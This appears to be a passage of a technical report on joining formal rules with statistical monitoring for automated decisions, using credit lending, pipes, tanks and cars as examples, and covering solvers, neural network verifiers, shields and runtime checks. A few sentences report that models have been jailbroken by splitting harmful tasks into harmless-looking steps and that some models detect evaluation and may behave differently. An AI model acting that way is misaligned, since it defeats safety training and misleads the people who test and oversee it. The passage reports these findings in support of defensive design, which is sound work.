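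In other domains, outcomes are known quickly. An electricity grid operator can compare each forecast of the next hour's demand with actual demand an hour later, which gives it 8,760 labelled cases a year. If the share of forecasts that miss by more than an acceptable margin doubles from 5% to 10%, the operator should be able to detect the change within two or three weeks. It therefore does not need formal rules to compensate for missing outcomes, though it may have other reasons to add them.

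The premise is strong for consumer credit but weak wherever feedback is prompt. Even in credit, it supports rules only for conditions the lender can check in advance. Lenders can't know in advance whether a borrower will repay, so they must still estimate that statistically.

### Groups hidden in an average

Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one, shows how an average can hide a group. Suppose the lender asks for 90% coverage. Its prediction sets contain the true outcome for 92% of the applicants in a group that makes up 95% of the total, and for only 52% of the rest. Overall coverage is

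$$0.95 \times 92\% + 0.05 \times 52\% = 90\%$$

The method's guarantee holds, but if each set contains a single outcome, the sets for the smaller group are hardly more reliable than a coin toss.

The lender would prefer a guarantee that holds for each applicant, given everything in her file:

$$P(\text{the set contains the true outcome} \mid \text{file} = x) \ge 0.9 \quad \text{for every } x$$

*Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution-free Prediction Bands for Non-parametric Regression* (Lei and Wasserman, 2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population. To see why, consider a loan applicant whose file lists her exact income, age and payment history, and matches no past borrower's file. Imagine two populations that are identical except that people with files almost exactly like hers always repay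 in one and always default in the other. Such people are so rare that the lender's past loans would almost certainly include none of them, so its data would look the same in both populations.

A method that guarantees 90% coverage in both populations must include "default" in the borrower's prediction set at least 90% of the time, and "repay" at least 90% of the time. The set therefore contains both outcomes at least 80% of the time, and a set with both gives the lender no information. For numerical predictions, such as the amount a lender will lose, the same reasoning shows that the prediction intervals have infinite expected length.

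*The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) examines a weaker goal. A lender might settle for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of applicants, including groups that nobody has thought of. It can achieve this by running the ordinary method with a miss rate of 0.5% instead of 10%, because even if all the misses fell within one group of 5%, they would affect only a tenth of its members. However, this makes the prediction sets much larger, and the paper proves that, without further assumptions, no method can do substantially better.

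These results rule out a guarantee for every conceivable group, but the lender can still check the groups it can name. Among 2,000 labelled loans, a group that makes up 5% has about 100, which is enough to tell 52% coverage from 90%. The lender could then calibrate the method separately for that group. It can't do this for every combination of characteristics, because twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant define about a million combinations, more than the number of decisions the lender makes in eight years.

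Applying a rule to everyone doesn't make a model's predictions any better for a small minority. A model could comply with the 40% limit for every applicant and still wrongly refuse most members of that minority. Hidden groups are a good reason to distrust an overall average, but they are mainly a reason to collect more detailed statistics and only a weak argument for rules.

### Change and manipulation

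Statistical guarantees depend on some link between the cases the lender has measured and the cases still to come. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and in 1993 nobody could use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. A sequential test like the one Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed remains valid when conditions change, but it raises an alarm only after the change has affected enough decisions.

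The 40% limit doesn't depend on the mix of applicants, and the check blocks every forbidden approval, however many the model proposes. But a rule can become outdated. Guo and colleagues warn of "symbolic concept drift", in which the definitions or regulations stored in a system no longer match the real ones. If a regulator lowered the limit to 35% and the lender forgot to update its program, loans above 35% and up to 40% would be unlawful but still pass the check.

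Manipulation is harder to handle statistically than ordinary change because the attacker chooses the cases. Suppose the lender's model has a flaw that affects one ordinary application in a million. A broker who discovers the flaw can submit a hundred applications in a week that exploit it. The lender's estimate of one in a million was right for ordinary applications, but it does not predict how often the model will fail on the broker's.

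Language models have many flaws of this kind. Guo and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a benchmark in which models trained to refuse harmful requests still complied when the task came as a series of harmless-looking steps. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. These models may behave differently at other times, which is another reason test results may not carry over to real use.

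The survey includes some evidence that rules help against attackers. RoboGuard, a safety system for robots controlled by language models, works out which safety rules apply in the robot's surroundings and makes the robot's plans follow them. Guo and colleagues report that it cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92% to 2.5% in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. This is a large improvement on inputs for which past averages are least informative. But 2.5% is also a measured rate, and an attacker who studied the guard might achieve a higher one.

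Attackers can also exploit the rules. An applicant who knows the 40% limit can work out what income to put on a forged payslip. Suppose about 60 approved files a month normally fall between 39% and 40%, and one month 300 do. Each file passes the check, so only someone who counts across files will notice the cluster. Such a cluster is strong evidence that applicants or brokers are adjusting the figures. A lender that expects manipulation needs both the rule and monitoring, because the rule works for any applicant as long as the facts in the file are true, and monitoring can reveal when they aren't.

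### Duties that apply to every case

If three of the lender's 6,000 approvals in March exceed the 40% limit, the violation rate is 0.05%. A monitor with a tolerance of 0.1% would raise no alarm, even though the lender has made three loans that its policy forbids. If the limit came from a law, a low violation rate would not be a defence, as Rhodes argues. Unlike the other premises, this one would hold even if the lender had unlimited data and a stable population.

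Some law treats each automated decision separately. Guo and colleagues cite an EU Court of Justice ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Under the ruling, producing an automated credit score counts as a decision about the person if a lender relies heavily on the score. The person then has rights under data protection law, however well the scores work for everyone else.

Duties about rates, such as equalised odds, still need statistics. Even a duty to get every case right could be checked without a formal rule, for example by a loan officer reading all 6,000 files. A program is cheaper and more consistent, but a human reader may be better at judging a criterion like "the disclosure is adequate".

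Guo and colleagues also say the EU AI Act creates pressure for stronger checks. Most of the Act's requirements for AI providers apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and have a plan for monitoring the system after release. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template for that plan, and that organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

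None of these duties prescribes symbolic rules or formal proofs. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance, which is a statistical requirement. A lender might well add a hard limit to control a risk it has identified, but the Act leaves the choice of method to the provider. Technical standards may give more detail. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will set out how providers can comply, and following them will create a presumption of conformity once the EU has published them in its Official Journal.

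The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists creditworthiness assessment, the pricing of life and health insurance, and critical infrastructure among the uses this date covers. For AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

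According to the regulation's recitals, the dates were postponed because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The new dates will apply even if the standards are late again. Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that starts using a model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore go years without being subject to them.

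The AI Act gives this premise little direct support. Many of its duties concern processes, and Guo and colleagues consider process audits inadequate. Duties about single decisions come more from sector rules and firms' own policies. Where such a duty forbids a specific act, the premise holds fully, and no statistical method can replace checking each case.

### What rules cannot supply

All five premises are about weaknesses of statistical monitoring. Even if they always held, they would not show that formal rules correct those weaknesses.

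Somebody has to foresee a harm before they can write a rule against it. Suppose a group of fraudsters applies to the lender with stolen identities, and every file passes because it shows a verified income and payments of 25%. The fraud becomes visible only when someone compares files and notices, for example, that forty applicants gave the same phone number. The lender can then write a rule against shared phone numbers, but it needed monitoring to discover the pattern.

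Rule coverage, the share of harmful decisions that some rule forbids, measures how serious this problem is. If 50 of the lender's decisions in a month are harmful and its rules forbid 10 of them, rule coverage is 20%, and perfect enforcement still leaves 40 harmful decisions. To estimate rule coverage, the lender needs a representative sample of harmful decisions, including wrongful refusals, so it faces the same problems of late and missing outcomes when it judges its rules.

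A rule check also depends on the facts it uses, and these may be estimates. Guo and colleagues concede this for systems in which a neural network identifies the facts and a symbolic program reasons from them. An auditor can verify the reasoning but can't guarantee that the network identified the facts correctly, and the survey rates such systems "low" on verification. Suppose the lender uses a model to read incomes from photographs of payslips, and it misreads 1% of them. If the check itself works perfectly, a forbidden loan can pass only when some fact is wrong, so

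$$P(\text{a forbidden loan passes}) \le P(\text{some fact is wrong})$$

If payslip readings are the only source of error, and approved files have the same 1% error rate, this inequality allows up to 60 forbidden loans among 6,000 approvals. The real number is probably much smaller because most misreadings leave the applicant on the same side of the limit. But to use the inequality to show that fewer than one loan in a million is forbidden, the lender has to show that the model misreads fewer than one payslip in a million. That takes about 3 million correct readings, the same impractical number needed to measure rare failures directly.

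Multiplying the error rates of the loan model and the check is valid only if the two fail independently. In that case, if the model proposes a forbidden loan once in 1,000 decisions and the check misses one forbidden loan in 1,000, a forbidden loan gets through once in a million decisions. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for critical systems that run three programs, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

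Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot justify the assumption of independence, because showing that joint failures are that rare takes as long as testing the whole system. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. The lender's model and its rule check are even more obviously connected. Both use the same income figure, so a forged payslip that gets past one will often get past the other.

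Whether rules add anything to statistical monitoring therefore depends on the failure, the duty and the facts available:

| Condition | Rules add something if | Rules add little if |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency and severity | One failure is intolerable, and a short program can recognise it | Failures are frequent enough to count or cheap enough to absorb |
| Timing of outcomes | The firm can check the condition before any outcome is known | The outcome itself is what matters, such as whether a borrower repays |
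| Differences between groups | Every group is subject to the same stated limit | The model is less accurate for some groups |
| Change and manipulation | The same act stays forbidden whoever applies | The rule is out of date, or applicants can falsify the facts |
| Type of duty | A law or policy forbids a specific act in every case | The duty concerns a rate, or calls for a judgement that no program can make |
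| Knowledge of the harm | Somebody has foreseen the harm and can define it | The harm is new, or visible only across many cases |
| Quality of the facts | The facts come from reliable records | A model estimates the facts, and its errors are more common than the failures the rule should prevent |

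## Symbolic constraints and how they are checked

A lender that wants to enforce rules must write them in a language a program can evaluate. It must also decide whether to apply them while training the model, before putting it into use, or each time the model makes a decision.

### Rule languages

The simplest kind of rule is a numerical limit, such as "no loan is larger than 50,000", which a program checks with one comparison. If-then rules combine several conditions using "and", "or" and "not". One example is the lender's rule that an approval requires verified income and payments of at most 40%. Another is the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, which is among the driving requirements that Giunchiglia and colleagues used.

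An if-then rule over a fixed list of facts can't follow a chain whose length nobody knows in advance. Suppose the lender forbids its employees to approve loans to companies they control, whether directly or through other companies. Datalog, a rule language that grew out of database research, can express this because it derives new facts from old ones:

```
controls(X, Y)  :- owns(X, Y).
controls(X, Z)  :- owns(X, Y), controls(Y, Z).
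forbidden(Loan) :- approved(X, Loan), borrower(Loan, Y), controls(X, Y).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". Suppose an employee, Ana, owns Birch Ltd, and Birch owns Cedar Ltd. The first line establishes that Birch controls Cedar, and the second then establishes that Ana controls Cedar. If Ana approved a loan to Cedar, the third line marks it as forbidden. The same three lines would work for a chain of twenty companies, and the program always finishes, because it can only combine names that are already in the data. However, Datalog systems normally treat any fact they can't derive as false. If the ownership register leaves out Birch's stake in Cedar, the program treats Ana as not controlling Cedar, and the loan passes.

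Temporal logic adds conditions on order and timing, such as "always", "eventually" and "within three minutes". (It isn't strictly more powerful than Datalog, since its basic forms can't follow chains of ownership.) One version, signal temporal logic, deals with measured quantities and can also compute by how much a rule holds or fails. Take a rule for a water pipe: whenever the pressure $p$ exceeds 8 bar, it must drop below 6 bar within three minutes. In symbols,

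$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(p > 8 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\; p < 6\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}$ means "at some moment in the next three minutes". To get the margin, replace "at every moment" with a minimum, and "at some moment" and "or" with a maximum. The rule holds at a given moment if the pressure is at most 8 or soon falls below 6, so the margin is

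$$\rho = \min_t\, \max\Big(8 - p(t),\ \max_{t \le s \le t+3} \big(6 - p(s)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the readings for minutes 0 to 6 are 7.0, 8.4, 9.0, 7.2, 5.5, 5.0 and 5.8 bar.

| Minute | Pressure | 8 − pressure | Highest value of 6 − pressure, from now to 3 minutes ahead | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
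| 3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In minutes 4 to 6, the pressure is at least 2.2 bar below the upper limit, so those readings can't lower the minimum. The margin is 0.5 bar, so the rule would still hold if every reading were wrong by less than 0.5 bar. With a deadline of two minutes instead of three, the value for minute 1 would be −0.4, and the signal would violate the rule.

An operator looking at this signal at minute 3 could not have reached either conclusion, because the pressure had exceeded 8 bar at minute 1 and there was still a minute left for it to fall below 6.

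### Checking a loan with a solver

A loan file can be incomplete in a similar way, and a solver can show when that matters. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold together. Suppose a model approves a loan for an applicant who has a verified income of 3,000 and would owe payments of 1,350, or 45% of income. The lender gives the solver these facts and the rule, which limits payments to 40% of income, or 1,200 here. The facts and the rule can't all be true, so the solver reports that the conditions are unsatisfiable, and the lender knows that the approval breaks the rule. Many solvers can also list the conflicting conditions, which gives the lender a reason to record.

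If the solver had found no conflict, the lender would not yet know that the loan complied. The facts might be compatible with the rule and also with its violation. The lender therefore needs a second query, which tests the facts together with the opposite of the rule:

| Can the facts and the rule both hold? | Can the facts and the opposite of the rule both hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Complies |
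| No | Yes | Violates |
| Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| No | No | The facts contradict each other |

If the applicant's employer hasn't confirmed her income yet, the payments are still 1,350 but the file contains no verified income, so the solver can try any value. The approval would comply with an income of 4,000 but not with 3,000. The answer to both queries is therefore yes, and the result is undetermined until the lender knows whether the verified income is at least 3,375. Missing facts don't always matter, though, since a refusal complies whatever the applicant earns.

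Many programs return only "pass" or "fail", so they would have to count a loan with missing data as one or the other. Suppose that 12 of 6,000 approvals exceed the limit, and another 300 have no verified income on file. If the lender counts the 300 as passes, it reports a violation rate of 0.2% and pays out 300 loans without knowing whether its policy allows them. If it counts them as violations, the rate is 5.2%, and its engineers may look for a fault in the model when the real problem is slow paperwork. To correct a violation, the lender has to change its decision, but for these 300 loans it needs to get the missing income documents.

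A solver can also run out of time before reaching a result. This is very unlikely with a few comparisons, but it is common when the conditions describe a neural network. The lender should record timeouts separately from missing facts, because getting a payslip from the applicant won't fix a timeout.

### Rules in training and in the model's structure

A developer can use rules while training a model, so that it proposes fewer forbidden decisions in the first place. One example of a training penalty for broken rules is semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018:

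$$\text{semantic loss} = -\ln P(\text{the model's output satisfies the rule})$$

Suppose a network gives a traffic light a 90% probability of being red and a 60% probability of being green. The method treats the two labels as independent, so the light has a 54% probability of being both and a 46% probability of satisfying the rule that it can't be both. The penalty is $-\ln 0.46$, or about 0.78. If training lowers the probability of green to 10%, the probability of satisfying the rule rises to 91% and the penalty falls to about 0.09.

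Like other penalties of this kind, semantic loss encourages a network to follow the rules but does not guarantee that it will. The training data may themselves break the rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that the driving dataset contains vehicles labelled as both incoming and outgoing, which is impossible. A network that obeys every rule on its training data may still break one on a new video.

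Building the rule into the model's output layer does ensure compliance. In the diabetes example, a developer can stop the predicted risk from falling over a longer period by having the network predict, for each year $j$, the chance $h_j$ that a patient who is still healthy develops diabetes in that year. A fixed final step then computes the risk within $k$ years:

$$\text{risk}_k = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_k)$$

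If the yearly chances of falling ill are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the cumulative risks after one, two and three years are 1%, 2.98% and 3.47%. Each additional year multiplies the chance of staying healthy by at most 1, so the cumulative risk can never fall, whatever the network predicts. Even an untrained network would produce consistent risks, though they would be meaningless. Giunchiglia and colleagues report that in several studies, models built to satisfy their requirements also performed better.

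The lender could similarly add a final step that changes "approve" to "refuse" whenever payments exceed 40% of verified income. This step gives the same guarantee as a separate check on each decision and depends on the same income figure.

### Proving a property before use

After training a neural network, a developer can try to prove that it obeys a rule for every input in some region. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that someone who could define correct behaviour completely probably wouldn't need a neural network. Developers therefore verify partial requirements, such as a limit on one output.

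*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver for networks built from ReLUs, functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Fixing which of these two cases applies to each ReLU reduces the network to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of cases, too many to try one by one.

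Reluplex avoids trying most of them. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear conditions, by letting ReLUs be temporarily wrong:

1. Write the network and the opposite of the desired property as linear conditions plus one condition for each ReLU.
2. Find numbers that satisfy the linear conditions, ignoring the ReLUs.
3. Look for a ReLU whose numbers don't match, such as one with an input of 2 and an output of 5. Change one of the numbers to fit, then repair any linear conditions this has broken.
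4. If repairs don't settle a ReLU, split the problem into its two cases and solve each separately.
5. If every condition holds, the numbers describe a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property is proved.

The solver often needs few splits, but in the worst case the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The Reluplex paper proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

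The team tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network took five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scored five possible advisories. One property was that a network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. According to the paper, these networks were ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse. Proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

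Most leading verifiers now start with bounds instead of exact solutions. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives a small example. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the output is $z = y_1 + y_2$. A simple verifier computes a range of −2 to 2 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$, then adds the two ranges to get −4 to 4 for $z$. The true range of $z$ is only −2 to 2, because $z = 2x_1$.

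Suppose the property is that $z$ never exceeds 3. This is true, but the simple verifier returns "unknown" because its bounds are too loose to show whether a violation exists. A more careful verifier tracks how $y_1$ and $y_2$ depend on the same inputs and gets the exact range. If its bounds are too loose for a larger network, it can split the problem into smaller regions and bound each one, but this makes the running time exponential again.

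### What current verifiers can handle

In the 2026 contest results from Ladner and colleagues, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about the small ACAS Xu networks, with a time limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed a change to only one pixel. On the cut-down vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters, it proved only 123 of 200 properties. Those 200 exclude the easiest problems, so the result understates how often it would succeed on ordinary pictures. For networks that recognise road signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples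 to 36 of 45 properties, and no verifier proved any of the 45.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues warn in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that this can drastically reduce ordinary accuracy. One contest network trained this way classified 84% of test pictures correctly. A verifier could prove for only 66% of the test pictures that the answer was right and would stay right under tiny changes to the pixels. For a similar network trained to resist changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%.

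Memory is another limit. The *Scaling* paper calculates that the weights of a single very wide layer take up about 4 GB, before counting the verifier's intermediate results. Splitting the weights between two graphics processors reduced peak memory use by 34–39% in its tests on wide networks, but that isn't enough to make much larger networks verifiable.

These methods are far from able to verify language models. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times more than the largest network in the contest. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write that verification of transformers, the design behind language models, "still remains at a very early stage". They tested small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, checking whether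 the judgement would stay the same after small changes to the numbers that represent each word. Such changes might cover replacing a word with a synonym.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied its method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It certified the model's choice of next word-piece for 40% of 50 samples, within a tiny region around each input. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor of 2, because a factor of 1.5 had allowed some false certificates. With the larger factor, 450 checks across GPT-2 and a smaller model found no false certificates. This is encouraging, but it is statistical evidence rather than proof, because the factor was chosen by experiment.

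*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that limiting how sharply a transformer's output can respond to any change in its input is not a worthwhile way round the problem, because the limit reduces accuracy too much and the resulting guarantees are too weak.

Another approach is to verify a small network that filters text for a larger one. In one contest problem, a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them, for example by whether they ask if the user is talking to a robot. The verifier checks the network's output over a box, a range of values for each number, that contains a sentence and several rewordings of it. The best verifiers proved 418 of 1,080 such properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. However, a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. A proof also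 doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the contest gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner was among them, with one such answer. A verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. This could be an advance, but few if any of those properties were false, so the set could not reveal whether a verifier was wrongly reporting success. ACT had ten penalties on other problems.

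Vibecheck, which came second and had no penalties in the main track, was written in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The lack of penalties is good evidence that it works, but this evidence comes from testing, and the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. They catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

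A proof can be correct but about the wrong quantities. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) describes a simulated car whose neural network must keep it on a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. The network needs sensor readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1. The requirement covers readings within 3.25 metres of the centre, but the verifier receives only the condition that inputs lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. An engineer checking that query by eye could easily miss an error. If the car's software used a different scale from the proof, the proof would not apply to the car.

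Daggitt and colleagues built a tool that takes one specification in metres and translates it into a training penalty, verifier queries, and a form that can be used in a proof about the whole car. The proof shows that the car never leaves the road as long as the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres.

### Checking each decision at run time

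A runtime check doesn't need to analyse the model. The lender's program compares payments of 1,350 with a limit of 1,200 in the same way whether a network with 13,000 parameters or a large language model proposed the loan. Rules can therefore be applied to language models that nobody can verify. However, the lender discovers a forbidden approval only when the model proposes it, and needs a fallback ready.

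Rules about time are harder to enforce in this way. Once the pressure in the pipe has stayed above 6 bar for three minutes after exceeding 8 bar, the program can report the violation but not prevent it. To prevent it, the operator needs an earlier trigger, such as a rule that opens a relief valve if the pressure is still above 7 bar after one minute. Choosing that trigger requires knowing how fast the valve lowers the pressure, which the original rule doesn't specify.

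When a decision passes, the check has proved that

$$\text{recorded facts} \wedge \text{decision} \;\models\; \text{rule}$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the rule holds in every situation consistent with the statements on its left. If the file records a verified income of 3,000 and payments of 1,050, a pass proves that, on those figures, the approval meets the written 40% limit. It doesn't prove that the applicant earns 3,000, that the written rule matches the policy, or that she will repay.

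The proof also applies only to the decision the program checked. If a loan officer later increases the loan and the payments rise to 1,250, the new loan breaks the limit even though the file still shows a pass. The lender has to run the check again after any change, and store the facts, the decision and the version of the rule with each result. An auditor can then repeat the check and confirm whether the loan that passed is the one the lender paid out.

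## Ways of joining rules and statistics

A lender with a model, a rule check and a statistical monitor must choose what order they run in and which can overrule the others. Five designs are common, and one system can use several.

| Design | Flow of information | Last word on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rule gate before the model | Input, rules, model | The gate on whether the model runs, the model on what it produces |
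| Rule check after the model | Input, model, rules, action | The rule check, or the person who handles blocked cases |
| Shield or switch | Current state and proposed action, safety check, action or safe substitute | The safety check |
| Uncertainty trigger | Model's uncertainty, then stricter rules or a person | The stricter rules or the person in uncertain cases, the model in the rest |
| Violation counts | Model's outputs, rules, log, monitor | The model, until someone reads the log and steps in |

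### Gates and checks

A gate tests the input. The lender could refuse to run its model on any file without a verified income, so that the model never has to estimate the figure. But the gate can't stop the model from approving a loan at 55% of income when the file is complete, so the lender would need a check on the output to prevent that.

Only some rules should block a model's output. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard constraints, which are mandatory, from soft ones, which allow exceptions and discretion. When a model drafts a care plan, for example, a clinical practice requirement may be hard and advice from an optional handbook soft. A blocking check suits hard constraints, while a developer can give soft ones to the model as guidance or turn them into warnings.

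If a language model drafted the decision, the program can return a failed draft with the broken rule and ask for another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this loop for tasks such as writing code or formal specifications, where an independent program can check the result. The loop is safe with an exact check, because a bad draft fails however often the model tries. With an imperfect check, each retry gives the model another chance to pass a bad draft. If the check wrongly passes 2% of bad drafts, and the model submits ten that differ enough to count as independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%.

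### Shields

A loan decision is over once the money is paid, but a controller makes a new decision every second, and each one limits what it can do next. A check that covers only the present may therefore come too late, so a shield also covers the steps that follow.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their worked example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

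Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the controller proposes opening the valve. After one second the tank would hold at most 97 litres, which breaks no rule, but the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and the level would reach 101 if nobody drew any water. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since 93 + 6 = 99. At low levels, three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4.

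A program works out these limits by treating the surroundings as an opponent:

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule.
2. Mark every state from which the opponent can force the system into a marked state, whatever the controller does.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing new to mark.
4. Allow any action that is certain to lead to an unmarked state.

The tank example has 602 states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), current methods can handle billions, though real applications may need far more.

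A shield can act before or after the model chooses. A pre-shield gives the model a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield replaces the model's chosen action if it is unsafe, which makes this kind of shield easier to add to a finished model. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the model rank its preferred actions so that the post-shield can take the first safe one. They also warn that a post-shield has to stay on after training. The model may have learned to propose unsafe actions because the shield always replaced them with safe ones.

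The guarantee holds only under the conditions that the engineers described. If a new pump delivers 3 litres a second, a valve opened at 93 litres can raise the level to 102. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly.

When every action carries some risk, no shield can absolutely guarantee safety. Engineers can instead build a shield that allows an action if the chance of disaster within a set number of steps can still be kept below a limit. In one test, a simulated drone delivered packages between buildings while the wind had a 5% chance of blowing it off course at each step. A zero-risk shield sent it on a long detour. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or with no shield.

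The total risk can exceed these limits even when a shield checks every step. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a limit of 10% over four steps and a choice between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. At each step, the shield checks only whether the system can stay within the limit from then on. It can if it takes the harmless action at every later step, so the shield allows the risky action every time. A model that takes the risky action four times in a row has a $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, chance of disaster. Some methods account for past risks, but they tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

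### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture lets a learned controller run until there is danger, then replaces it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed the architecture to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how the monitor can also return control to the high-performance controller when the system is safe and stable again.

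Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres a second, and the safe controller does nothing but brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the safe controller while an obstacle is still 42 metres away. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes 50 metres, so switching at 42 metres ends in a crash. The safe controller's recoverable region is the set of situations from which it can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that any safe switching rule is limited by how engineers characterise this region. If they assume the worst road everywhere,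 the car will brake when it doesn't need to.

Zheng and colleagues describe the design as separating "capability" from "authority". The learned controller provides the capability, but it may act only while the monitor's conditions hold. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switching, but not the learned controller.

### Uncertainty as a trigger

The designs above apply the same rules to every case. A lender can also use a statistical measure to set how strict the rules are. For example, the lender could apply the ordinary 40% check to most applicants and send those with ambiguous conformal prediction sets to a loan officer. For an unfamiliar file, it could lower the limit to 35% or ask for a second proof of income.

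Könighofer and colleagues note that a controller's shield can similarly tighten its risk limit when the model approaches unsafe regions and relax it as the model becomes more proficient. Zheng and colleagues want any component that turns sensor data into facts to report "unknown" when its uncertainty passes an agreed bound. Otherwise a later rule check will treat a guess as a fact.

The people who receive the uncertain cases may find that a rule is missing. In Xu and colleagues' design, a program checks the output against the known rules, then a person reviews it. If the person finds an inconsistency that no rule covers, the system adds a rule and runs the case again. In a project on predicting financial distress, exchanges between the model and an audit office's staff exposed inconsistencies in the office's criteria, which led to changes. A rule written after one awkward case may block many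 ordinary ones, so it would be sensible to test it on past decisions first.

An uncertainty trigger does not fire when the model is confident but wrong. Even rules too loose to block anything can catch some of those errors.

### Counting violations over time

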